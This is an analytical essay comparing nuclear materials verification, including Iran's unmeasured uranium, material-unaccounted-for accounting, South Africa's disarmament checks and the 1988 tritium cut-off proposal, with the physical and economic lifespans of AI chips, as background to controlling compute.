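Because of the attacks, inspectors also no longer know where the material is. They don't remeasure every container on each visit. They rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has touched the contents since the last measurement, which the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had decided to withdraw all its inspectors by the end of June 2025. It can no longer give the size or composition of the stockpile. It also doesn't know how many centrifuges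 Iran has, because it has not had access to the workshops that make them since February 2021.

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) cites a confidential report of November 2026 in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. The uncertainty matters because a plant for enriching 60% uranium to weapon grade would be much smaller than one starting from natural uranium, and so easier to hide.

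The IAEA and Iran signed an arrangement in Cairo in September 2025 to restore inspections, but Iran declared it void that November. Since then inspectors have seen only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, most recently in September 2026. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), which also reports an American offer of up to $20 million for information about the programme.

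The United States wants Iran to give up the uranium. A draft memorandum between the two governments from June 2026 would require Iran at minimum to dilute it, according to officials who read the draft to Associated Press reporters (*US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). Dilution would be reversible, but it would set Iran back considerably while its enrichment plants are out of action. In November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that Iran would not send the uranium abroad under any deal with the United States (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). By 21 November talks had stalled over the stockpile, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026), which relays another outlet's report.

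The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb. They also left the United States and its allies negotiating over uranium that nobody outside Iran has measured for almost 18 months.

### Material unaccounted for

If inspectors do get back in, they will have to compare what they find with what ought to be there. Nuclear accountants call the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

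MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plutonium plant's books show that it started the year with 1,000 kilograms, received 500 and shipped 480. It should have 1,020. If staff do a physical count and measure only 1,012, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a first bomb.

MUF is almost never exactly zero, even when nobody has stolen anything, because some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes or goes out with the waste, and every measurement has some error. Measurement error can also hide a theft. If a thief took 8 kilograms from a plant whose instruments read 8 kilograms too high, MUF would be zero.

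The problem is worse at large plants. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the typical error in its annual balance is 1% of that, the error is about 80 kilograms. A loss must be roughly 3.3 times the typical error for accountants to have a 95% chance of noticing it while keeping false alarms to 5%. Here that is about 260 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Inspectors use cameras, seals and surprise visits partly because accounting alone can't show whether plutonium is missing.

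The United States has published the best-known example of such a gap. The Department of Energy's account of American plutonium from 1944 to 2009 gives an "inventory difference", its term for MUF, of 2.4 tonnes. An earlier version, covering the first 50 years, gave 2.8 tonnes. The department attributes the gap mainly to poor measurement, especially in the early decades, to overestimates of how much the reactors had made, and to plutonium left in equipment and waste. This explanation is plausible for a programme that began in a wartime rush and went on to make or acquire more than 110 tonnes, and there is no public evidence of a large theft. But 2.4 tonnes is enough for about 600 warheads at 4 kilograms each, and is equal to most of China's stock of weapons plutonium.

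Errors in accounting for plutonium matter for much longer than most accounting errors. A company that lost track of some lorries in 1976 has no reason to look for them now, but plutonium that went missing that year has barely decayed, and whoever has it could still use it in a weapon after some chemical cleaning.

### Checking South Africa's past production

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six from highly enriched uranium and had begun a seventh before dismantling them around 1990. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that autumn, but President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal the weapons until March 1993. Inspectors had to check both that the material on the list existed and that the list was complete.

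The first required counting and measuring. For the second, they had to reconstruct how much HEU the country's pilot enrichment plant could have made since the 1970s. Enrichment doesn't destroy U-235, so all the U-235 that went into the plant should be in the product, the waste or losses. If the known product and waste contain too little U-235, some HEU may be missing.

Small errors in measuring the leftover uranium make a large difference to estimates of how much highly enriched uranium (HEU) a plant produced. Suppose a plant processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 720 kilograms of U-235. If the leftover uranium is 0.40% U-235, the plant made about 357 kilograms of 90% HEU. If it is 0.38%, the plant made about 379 kilograms. An error of 0.02 percentage points could therefore leave 22 kilograms of HEU unaccounted for, nearly enough for a bomb.

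The inspectors' first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy in the U-235. They went through the plant's daily operating records, interviewed the people who had run it and checked the records against the remaining material. They concluded that the declared amount of HEU was consistent with what the plant could have produced. They compared the HEU with the records of the dismantled weapons and found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back.

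That is a finding of consistency, and it can't exclude a small hidden amount. It is probably about as good a result as anyone could expect, because conditions were unusually favourable. South Africa had one small plant making HEU, which had stopped only the year before the inspectors arrived. The records survived, and the government wanted the inspectors to believe them.

The older nuclear powers would be much harder to check. In a chapter of *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, a volume on verifying reductions in nuclear weapons that Göttsche and Glaser edited, Sharon Squassoni and Göttsche find the IAEA's existing methods insufficient for states that produced large stocks with no outside monitoring. They call for "nuclear archaeology", which reconstructs past production from physical evidence and records. In some old reactors, for example, scientists can estimate how much plutonium the reactor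 made by measuring how neutrons have changed trace elements in the graphite.

In the same volume, Mona Dreicer suggests a less demanding start, in which states first declare only their totals of warheads, HEU and separated plutonium, without any checks, and add detail as trust grows. Sébastien Philippe proposes that states make detailed declarations at the outset in secure form and reveal the contents to inspectors in stages, so that a state could not later revise its history unnoticed.

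*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. Material accounts that balanced perfectly at every declared plant would not reveal plutonium made at an undeclared one.

Delay also makes the work harder, because evidence of past production disappears long before the plutonium decays. Governments demolish old reactors, files go missing and the people who ran the plants die. Even an impressive estimate of Russia's 88 tonnes of weapons plutonium, accurate to within 2%, would leave an uncertainty of almost 1.8 tonnes, enough for about 440 warheads.

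## What does tritium, the bomb material that does decay, show?

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in most modern warheads, has a half-life of 12.3 years, so any store of it shrinks by about 5.5% a year. After 50 years without production, a country would have only 6% of its tritium left but almost all its plutonium. Tritium is therefore the nuclear material most like an ageing AI chip, and some arms controllers once hoped to use its decay much as Belfield hopes to use the ageing of chips.

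### What tritium does in a warhead

Tritium can't sustain a chain reaction. Designers use it to make more of the plutonium split before the core blows apart. As a warhead arms itself, a few grams of tritium flow into the pit together with deuterium, a stable form of hydrogen. The chain reaction heats the gas to tens of millions of degrees, and the tritium and deuterium fuse, releasing neutrons that split many more plutonium atoms. Weapon designers call this boosting. *Awash in Tritium* (Cochran, Paine and Norris, 1991), written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, compares it to a jet fighter's afterburners. A boosted warhead needs less fissile material and less conventional explosive for the same yield, so it can be lighter.

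They put the average at about 4 grams of tritium per warhead. As the tritium decays, the yield hardly changes until the tritium falls below a certain level, then drops steeply. According to a 2020 commentary from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the British Trident warhead yields about 100 kilotons (equivalent to 100,000 tonnes of TNT) with tritium but would yield only about 0.3 kilotons without it. This is presumably because the weakened primary could no longer set off the second stage. Kalinowski and Colschen (1995) also conclude, in *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*, that losing all its tritium would greatly reduce the yield of the American arsenal.

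The tritium gas sits in a small steel bottle outside the pit, and military staff replace the bottle before the tritium runs too low. The old bottle goes back to the Savannah River Site, where workers separate the remaining tritium from the helium formed by decay and put the tritium in new bottles. Cochran and colleagues estimate that a bottle stayed in a warhead for 6.7 years on average. If a warhead needs at least 3 grams to work properly, its bottle must start with 4.4 grams to last 6.7 years, or 5.9 grams to last 12 years.

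### The 1988 proposal

In 1988, J. Carson Mark, Thomas Davies, Milton Hoenig and Paul Leventhal proposed in the journal Science that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop making tritium. The two countries would then have to keep retiring warheads as their supplies decayed. Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, argued that this would create a "built-in deadline" for arms reductions, according to Smith (1989) in *Groups Urge Nuclear Arms Control By Limiting Production of Materials*, a Washington Post article.

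The United States had little production to give up at the time. The three Savannah River reactors that made its tritium had all stopped in 1988 because of safety and operating problems.

Suppose a country has 20,000 warheads that each need 4 grams of tritium, and exactly the 80 kilograms required to fill them. After *t* years without production, it can fill 20,000 × (1/2)<sup>t/12.3</sup> warheads.

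| Years after the cut-off | Tritium left | Warheads it can fill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 kg | 20,000 |
| 5 | 60 kg | 15,100 |
| 12.3 (one half-life) | 40 kg | 10,000 |
| 20 | 26 kg | 6,500 |
| 24.6 (two half-lives) | 20 kg | 5,000 |

The country would have to retire about 1,100 warheads in the first year but fewer than 300 in the last, because a fixed share of the remaining tritium decays each year. The plutonium in the retired warheads would hardly change, so a government that later resumed tritium production could put them back into service.

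The Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group that Leventhal ran, estimated that the superpowers would have to retire up to half of 25,000 warheads. The 25,000 figure presumably covers only long-range weapons, since the United States alone had about 23,000 warheads of all kinds.

### Objections and replies

Two views of the halt at Savannah River emerged at a workshop co-sponsored by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. Some people thought the coming tritium shortage threatened the American deterrent, and others saw an opening for an arms control agreement.

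Governments can take tritium from retired warheads and put it into others, and the table already assumes that the country reuses every gram. Reuse lets a government choose which warheads to keep, but it doesn't slow the decay. With reuse, a government that was already planning to cut its arsenal feels no pressure from decay until it has finished cutting.

Governments can also use less tritium per warhead. Cochran pointed out in 1988 that the military normally let 20% to 25% of a warhead's tritium decay before replacing it, apparently without harming the yield. Half the usual refill would therefore keep a warhead acceptable for at least two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs*. But this works only until the warhead's tritium falls to the minimum it needs, so it probably helps for a few years at most.

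Scientists at Livermore argued that designers could get round a ban with warheads that need little or no tritium. The Hiroshima bomb contained none, and neither did an American artillery shell still in the stockpile in 1991. But such warheads need more fissile material and explosive for the same yield, so they are heavier, and a country might have to change its missiles to carry them. New designs would also be hard to trust without nuclear tests, so Livermore's objection was stronger in 1988, when both superpowers were still testing, than it is now.

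The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Federation of American Scientists supported a ban on making plutonium but opposed the tritium cut-off, because it might not affect American and Soviet weapons equally. SIPRI replies that tritium decays at the same rate for everyone. This only partly answers the objection, since states would start with different reserves and depend on tritium to different degrees. SIPRI notes that India and Pakistan may have weapons that use no tritium.

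Secret production is a harder problem because the quantities are so small. Livermore's scientists warned that a state could make tritium in power reactors or ship reactors. Making only 100 grams a year would offset the decay of about 1.8 kilograms, which is enough for some 450 warheads. Kalinowski and Colschen designed a system of controls meant to cover every way a state could divert more than one gram a year. SIPRI thinks inspectors would notice tritium production in a power reactor under IAEA safeguards, and that air-sampling stations could detect leaks. It goes too far in also saying that there is no point in hoarding tritium because it would decay. A state that had hidden twice what it needed could maintain its whole arsenal for 12 years.

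Linton Brooks, then on the staff of the National Security Council, called the proposal "a technical solution to a political problem". He objected that it would force cuts whether or not they made the country safer. Supporters can reply that a treaty would be a political decision, and that a member could leave if things went badly. SIPRI presents this freedom to withdraw as an attraction. But the freedom also makes the deadline much less binding, because a government could leave and restart its reactors once the losses became serious.

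### What happened after 1988

The superpowers never agreed to a cut-off, but the United States went through one anyway. In 1988 the Department of Energy began an urgent programme to build two new reactors to make tritium. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Official Calls Tritium Supply Stretchable*, Troy Wade, the department's acting head of defence programmes, told senators in early 1989 that the need to restart the old reactors was "becoming critical", though he thought existing supplies would last at least until the end of the year.

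The amount of tritium the country needed depended partly on policy. In 1990 the government began including a five-year reserve in its requirement. Cochran and colleagues thought the department had added the reserve to justify making tritium sooner. They calculated that, without the reserve, the existing supply would meet the needs of a 12,000-warhead arsenal until 2000.

Then the Cold War ended and the need for tritium fell sharply. GAO's *Nuclear Materials* (1993), a review by Congress's audit office, describes plans for a stockpile about 75% smaller than in 1988. The Department of Energy now expected its existing tritium and what it recovered from dismantled warheads to last until 2012, or until 2007 if it kept the five-year reserve untouched. It had already spent about $1.7 billion improving one of the old reactors, but it closed that one too.

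The date of 2012 is easy to check. Halving an arsenal leaves a country with twice as much tritium as it needs, so it runs short only when half of that has decayed, which takes one half-life. More generally, a cut from *N*<sub>0</sub> warheads to *N*<sub>1</sub> buys

time = 12.3 × log<sub>2</sub>(*N*<sub>0</sub>/*N*<sub>1</sub>) years

if the supply just met the country's needs at the start. A 75% cut is two halvings and buys 24.6 years, which from 1988 gives 2012. The rule also comes fairly close to the dates that Cochran and colleagues got from a more detailed model, which started from about 23,000 warheads in 1988 and did not count a reserve.

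| Warheads kept | Supply runs short, by the rule | By Cochran and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 2000 | 2000 |
| 6,200 | 2011 | 2009 |
| 4,000 | 2019 | 2014 |

The rule is too generous for small arsenals because the model includes 5 kilograms for the plants that process tritium and fill the bottles, whatever the arsenal's size, and assumes some types of warhead need more than the average.

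These deadlines eventually led to new production. In *The Department of Energy's Tritium Production Program*, Rowberg (2001) explains that START II, the treaty meant to make the deepest cuts, had not come into force. The president had told the department to plan for the larger arsenal allowed under START I, which would need new tritium by 2005. In December 1998 the department chose to make it in existing power reactors belonging to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company. Operators put rods containing lithium into the reactor, where lithium atoms absorb neutrons and split into tritium and helium. A trial with 32 rods, which started at the company's Watts Bar plant in 1997, produced 29 grams of tritium. The department estimated that the full programme would cost $1.2 billion to $2.9 billion over 40 years.

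Rods for producing tritium first went into the Watts Bar reactor in autumn 2003 and came out in spring 2005, almost 17 years after the last Savannah River reactor stopped. The programme grew slowly, partly because more tritium than expected leaked from the rods into the reactor's cooling water. In 2010 GAO judged that the country's ability to supply new tritium "is in doubt", according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *The Tritium Deficit*.

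Supply looks much better now. Senor (2026), in *Current Status and Future Plans for US Tritium Production*, reports that the number of rods in the first reactor rose from 240 per cycle in 2003 to 1,792 in 2020, when a second reactor at the plant also began production. The plan is for each reactor to make 1,920 grams every 18 months, or about 2.6 kilograms a year between them. Rowberg puts the need at about 1.5 kilograms a year for the START II arsenal and 3 kilograms for START I. In January 2026 NNSA (2026) announced that Savannah River had extracted tritium from rods 13 times in nine months. The previous record was eight times in a year.

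The American arsenal was cut because the Cold War ended, apparently not because tritium decayed. The cuts postponed the tritium shortage by more than a decade, and when it came closer, the government restarted production instead of retiring more warheads. This supports Brooks's doubt that decay would settle a question governments preferred to decide themselves, but it doesn't fully test Mark's proposal, since there was no treaty to break and no promise from Moscow to match. Loy (2025) no longer asks for a halt. *How Military Tritium Production in Civilian Reactors Can Further Non-proliferation Goals* argues for making tritium in civilian reactors, which he thinks would bring more openness and help create the conditions for disarmament.

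### Why control of production matters more for a decaying stock

A stock of tritium stops shrinking when production replaces what decays. If a country makes *p* kilograms a year, its stock settles at about *p*/0.055 kilograms, whatever its starting size. Making one kilogram a year sustains a stock of about 18 kilograms, enough for roughly 4,500 warheads.

The country with 20,000 warheads would need to make about 4.4 kilograms of tritium a year to keep them all supplied. If it could make only 1.1 kilograms a year, its stock would gradually fall to enough for 5,000 warheads, with enough for 12,500 after one half-life and 8,750 after two. Plutonium, by contrast, accumulates for as long as a country makes it.

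Anyone who could limit a rival's tritium production would eventually limit its usable arsenal, without seizing anything. If Belfield is right, chip sellers have a similar power. But the United States could escape its own tritium shortage because it needed only lithium rods and a power station that was already running. A country cut off from foreign chips would have to build its own chip factories, which is far harder, so in this respect control over chips looks more promising than control over tritium.

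Reuse is less encouraging for governments trying to control chips. The United States could rely on recycled tritium because it wanted fewer warheads each year, whereas AI companies usually want more compute, so reuse alone would not meet their needs. But they can keep running old chips or sell them to others, and chips have no fixed half-life from which a government could calculate how long they will remain in use.

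## How long does an AI chip keep working, and stay worth running?

Unlike tritium, which has a known half-life, an AI chip has no single lifespan. Its physical life is how long it works before it fails. Its economic life is how long it earns or saves more than it costs to run. Its accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads the purchase price in its books. A chip can reach the end of its accounting life while it still works and is profitable to run. In much of the public argument about whether chips "depreciate" quickly, people use evidence about one of these lives to answer a question about another.

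### How often chips fail

The most quoted figure is that 9% of H100s fail each year. It comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions to the job in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Meta blamed 148 of the interruptions on faulty GPUs and 72 on their memory. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, explains how these became an annual failure rate. Together they make 220 interruptions in 54 days, or about 1,490 a year, which is 9% of 16,384.

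But Meta was counting interruptions, not dead chips. The chips in a training run work in step, so a fault in one can force the whole job to restart. The faulty chip often recovers. Each A100 or H100 has up to 512 spare rows of memory. When a row goes bad, engineers reset the chip and it uses a spare row instead.

Newer data from Meta could be misread in the same way. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, in a job that used about 32,000 GPUs. If each interruption were a GPU failing for good, about 10% of the GPUs would fail each year, given eight GPUs to a server. But the causes included software bugs, maintenance, network cables and a firmware fault in the storage drives. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, so Meta has become better at avoiding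 them. It did so partly by quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs, so some chips were removed from the job.

Counts of replaced chips are better evidence of physical life. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports how many GPUs staff had to replace in the University of Illinois's Delta supercomputer, along with an analysis of its error logs. The yearly rates in the last column are GPUs replaced divided by chip-years (448 A100s for 895 days is 1,099 chip-years).

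| Chip | Number | Days observed | Serious errors logged | Replaced | Replaced per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 448 | 895 | 14,821 | 4 | 0.36% |
| H100 | 608 | 146 | 1,821 | 2 | 0.82% |

Staff replaced four A100s that had stopped booting and two H100s with memory faults that the spare rows could not fix. The A100s logged thousands of serious errors for each one replaced.

Two replacements are too few to give a precise rate, and the true rate for H100s could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1% and 3% a year. Delta's chips also ran under fairly easy conditions. The A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and the H100s 41%. The final version of *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) adds that liquid cooling kept the A100s at about 40°C and the H100s at about 37°C. A company that trains models around the clock probably loses chips at a higher rate.

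The difference between these rates adds up over time. Suppose a country has 10,000 chips and can't replace any. If 9% fail each year, about 6,200 still work after five years. At 3% a year, about 8,600 do, and at Delta's H100 rate, about 9,600.

### Supercomputers that ran for six or seven years

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a much larger group of GPUs, the 27,756 V100s in its Summit supercomputer. Zeoli writes that Oak Ridge ran them at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years and that only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct.

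The underlying study, *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024), is narrower. It covered January 2020 to May 2022 and found such errors on 112 chips, or 0.4%. That figure counts chips with errors, not chips that Oak Ridge replaced. Of the 33 chips that had the error more than once, Oak Ridge took 11 out of service.

Summit's chips also seem to have been used less heavily than "over 80%" suggests. Their average power draw over the period clustered around 21, 49 and 76 watts, while a V100 can draw 300. The 80% may be the share of time that users had booked the machine, whether or not their jobs kept the GPUs busy.

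The study is still useful on whether chips wear out. The number of double-bit errors stayed about the same from month to month, so the chips as a group showed no sign of deteriorating. High temperatures had little effect. But chips that had worked harder over their lifetimes were more likely to develop errors. Oles and colleagues compare this accumulated work to the mileage on a car.

Summit ran for almost six years before it closed in November 2024 (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2024). The laboratory had planned to close it a year earlier but kept it running because researchers were getting so much out of it. This meant replacing the old storage system, which was failing (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, 2024).

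Older chips did not always last so well. Titan, Summit's predecessor, ran for nearly seven years on 18,688 GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that the GPUs went through three rounds of rework in that time, two of them on the mechanical assembly around the chip. Titan lasted that long only because Oak Ridge could get the repairs done.

### Where "one to three years" comes from

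Some press reports still give a much shorter figure. *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* (Sayers, August 2026) says that GPUs last one to three years in data centres.

Zeoli traces this to a single 2024 post by an investor who writes as Tech Fund. The investor quoted an unnamed AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, who said that GPUs in cloud data centres are busy 60% to 70% of the time and at that rate last one or two years, three at most. Tom's Hardware, which spread the claim, could not verify who the architect was.

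The Delta figures make it hard to believe that GPUs last between one and three years. If failures were spread evenly between one and three years of age, about 325 of Delta's 448 A100s would have died within the 895 days, but only four did. Delta's chips were somewhat less busy than the ones the architect described, but that can't account for an 80-fold difference. Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself, were running at full use.

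The claim has still influenced serious work. *Lifespan of AI Chips* (Kshirsagar 2025), written for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that technical analyses have "converged" on one to three years, but its only evidence for physical wear is the unnamed architect's claim.

### Why cloud companies retire chips that still work

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have withdrawn three older generations of Nvidia GPU. Google and Microsoft both withdrew the K80 when it was about seven years old. Microsoft withdrew the V100 in September 2025, when it was eight. Google shut down its last P100s on 21 September 2026, which Zeoli counts as nine years after launch. Zeoli says chip failure was not the reason for any of these withdrawals.

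The end of software support is one likely reason. Nvidia dropped support for the V100's generation in August 2025 with version 13.0 of CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on its chips. An owner can keep using an older version, but that would be awkward for a cloud company whose customers expect current software. Newer chips also do far more work with the same electricity and floor space.

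These ages are counted from each model's launch. A cloud company may keep buying a chip for years after launch, so many of the V100s that Microsoft withdrew were presumably less than eight years old. The dates are good evidence that a design stays in commercial use for seven years or more, but weaker evidence of how long any individual chip does.

### When an old chip is worth running

A chip is worth running as long as it earns more in rent than it costs in electricity and hosting (the space, cooling and network connection that a data centre provides). The purchase price doesn't matter because the owner has already spent it. A company that uses its own chips can apply the same rule, replacing the rent with what it would pay for the same computing power elsewhere.

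Amazon launched the A100 at $4.10 an hour. By September 2026, according to Zeoli, A100s were renting for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour. Running one costs about $0.41 an hour, made up of $0.05 for electricity and $0.36 for hosting. The owner of an A100 bought in 2020 therefore still makes $0.61 to $1.17 above running costs for every hour that someone rents it. If the price of electricity tripled, the running cost would rise only to $0.51.

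Comparing Amazon's launch price with the 2026 rents gives a fall of about 18% a year, though the two aren't quite the same kind of price. If rents kept falling at that rate, they would reach $0.41 in another five to seven years, when the A100 design would be 11 to 13 years old. This projection uses two points, and rents have not fallen smoothly, but it suggests that an A100 could stay worth running for longer than any cloud company has yet kept a GPU.

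### What a shortage of electricity changes

The rule assumes that the owner has electricity to spare. Many data centres can't get more power, so an old chip there uses electricity that a newer one could turn into more computing. The table gives Nvidia's specifications for five generations of its chips, using the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training.

| Chip | Launched | Power (watts) | Trillion operations a second | Trillion operations a second per watt |
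|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 300 | 21 | 0.07 |
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 125 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 312 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 989 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2.5 |

These are peak speeds, and real programs reach only part of them. The big jump from the P100 to the V100 came from new circuits that only multiply matrices, the main calculation in AI. Since then, each generation has done roughly 1.8 times as much computation per watt as the one before.

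Ten megawatts can power 25,000 A100s or 10,000 B200s (counting only the power the chips use), and the B200s would do 3.2 times as much work. Jensen Huang has argued that a country with plenty of electricity can use more of the older chips. By these figures, matching 10,000 B200s would take about 80,000 A100s and 32 megawatts. That is expensive, but a country with spare power stations could do it if it can get that many chips and connect them.

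An owner short of electricity should compare chips by their rent per kilowatt. A kilowatt runs two and a half A100s, which together bring in $2.55 to $3.95 an hour at 2026 rents. It would run 1.4 H100s, which at $2.35 to $2.75 each would bring in $3.36 to $3.93. Replacing A100s with H100s would therefore gain the owner little or nothing.

A B200 uses the whole kilowatt, so it has to earn as much as the A100s it replaces and also cover its own purchase price. Suppose it costs $60,000, including its share of the server and network, and the owner rents it out 70% of the time for five years. The purchase then costs $1.96 per rented hour. If hosting costs the same per kilowatt, the swap pays only when a B200 rents for more than about $4.50 to $5.90 an hour. At lower rents, the owner earns more by keeping the old chips, even though they do less than a third of the work.

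A shortage of electricity can shorten an old chip's economic life, but it can also lengthen it. Fewer new data centres can open, so customers have to rent what is already running. Newer chips may also need different buildings, power supplies and cooling, so an owner can't always put them where the old ones were. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, has signed a contract for A100s into 2029, when the design will be nine years old. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes the contract to power constraints and older buildings.

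Elon Musk has argued that older chips can be more profitable than new ones for running trained models because they do more per watt, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk*. Nvidia's specifications indicate that newer chips do more per watt. The old chips' advantage is that their owners have already paid for them.

The comparison with newer chips matters only to an owner who can buy them. A country cut off from B200s has no reason to switch off an A100 to make room for one, and a shortage of computing power at home would raise the value of its A100s. Chips should therefore stay worth running longest where export controls work best.

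### H100 rents since 2023

Most of the evidence that chips lose value quickly comes from rental prices. Zeoli gives these figures for the H100, mostly from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A spot price is what customers pay without a long commitment.

| Date | Kind of price | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Rental | More than 8.00 |
| Mid-2024 | Spot | 4.77 |
| Early 2025 | Spot | 3.60 |
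| October 2025 | One-year contract | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | 2.35 |
| 14 September 2026 | Spot | 2.75 |

Contract prices are usually lower than spot prices, so the drop from $3.60 to $1.70 exaggerates the fall in 2025. The 38% rise between October 2025 and March 2026 is measured between prices of the same type. CoreWeave reported rising prices for A100s, H100s and H200s in the same quarter, and on-demand chips were sold out. In October 2026 Musk said that short-term rents were still rising, according to the Hungarian news site HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026).

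The fall in rental prices greatly reduced what owners earned. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. The owner rents it out 70% of the time and pays $0.40 an hour to run it. The chip earns $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, recovering its price in about 17 months. At $2.35 an hour, it would continue to earn about $12,000 a year. An owner who paid the same price but could charge only $1.70 an hour, the October 2025 rate, would need five years to recover the money.

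By October 2026 some used chips seemed to be worth more than they had cost new. HardverFokusz.hu reports, citing Silicon Data, that B200s were selling for 158% of their original price. TechSpot is vaguer, reporting that people were renting out or trading them at prices equivalent to 158%. In the electricity example, a B200 that cost 58% more would have to rent for about $5.60 to $7.00 before it was worth replacing A100s, so high prices for new chips also keep old ones running.

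Musk also claims that H100s are worth more now than when they first came out. This is harder to believe, since H100 rents in September 2026 were about a third of what they were in the summer of 2023. Few used AI chips are sold, and prices depend on a chip's condition and the system around it, so a handful of sales during a shortage can mislead. Even so, the reports are evidence against the idea that a chip is nearly worthless after three years.

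### The dispute over company accounts

A company normally spreads the expense of buying a chip evenly over the years it expects to use the chip, which accountants call straight-line depreciation. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to expenses over four years, but $5,000 a year over eight. A longer expected life therefore raises reported profits at first, although the company has spent the same money.

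By 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft and CoreWeave were spreading the cost of servers over up to six years, and Meta over five and a half. Amazon used six years until January 2025, when it cut the period to five for some servers because AI technology was developing so quickly. In 2020 several of these companies had used three or four years.

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 American housing crash, thinks these lives are much too long. According to Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, he estimated in November 2025 that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era".

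The mechanism he describes is real. If a company spends $60 billion on chips that last three years but spreads the cost over six, it reports $10 billion a year in expenses instead of $20 billion. Its profits are $10 billion a year too high for the first three years and $10 billion a year too low for the next three. A company that buys more chips each year puts off the correction, because it always has more new chips than old ones. If spending grows by 50% a year, Zeoli calculates, 61% of the chips are two years old or younger. But "fraud" seems too strong, because the companies publish the chip lifetimes they assume, and investors can disagree with them.

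Kshirsagar uses a similar argument to draw a conclusion about competition. If Microsoft spends $40 billion a year on computing hardware that really lasts three years, it should record about $13 billion a year in depreciation on each year's purchases, but assuming a six-year life cuts this to about $6.5 billion. He thinks low reported costs help the largest companies sell AI cheaply and lock in customers before the true costs appear. He also predicts that if the boom ends badly, newcomers won't be able to compete by buying three-year-old chips at very low prices. If he were right, old chips would be of little use to an excluded country either. He says he is open to being wrong and asks for corrections.

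His claim about physical wear rests on the unnamed architect, but he also argues that newer chips make old ones obsolete. He puts Nvidia's GB200 at four to five times the speed of an H100 for running finished models. That would lower what an H100 can earn, but not necessarily below what it costs to run. Suppose the new chip rents for $5 an hour and does 4.5 times as much work. Customers should then be willing to pay about $1.10 an hour for an H100, which costs $0.40 an hour to run. At that rent, the new chip would have to be more than 12 times as fast to make the H100 not worth running.

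Ma reports three points that Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, makes in reply to the critics. Better software has made the A100 two to three times faster than when Nvidia released it. Demand is growing for inference (running finished models), where a larger number of older chips can often replace the newest ones. And Chinese buyers, who can't get enough good chips, will buy American ones on the black market. This last point means that export controls have the awkward effect of helping to hold up the value of old chips.

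Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Huang said in October that Nvidia's chips stay useful for at least eight years, and suggested that lenders accept them as security for loans. Both have money at stake, but their claims fit the cloud retirements reasonably well.

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that the fact that old chips still work doesn't show that the accounting is right or that the investment was a good one. A company might depreciate a chip sensibly and still lose money on it. It might also need to keep buying new chips to stay competitive, even while its old ones still work.

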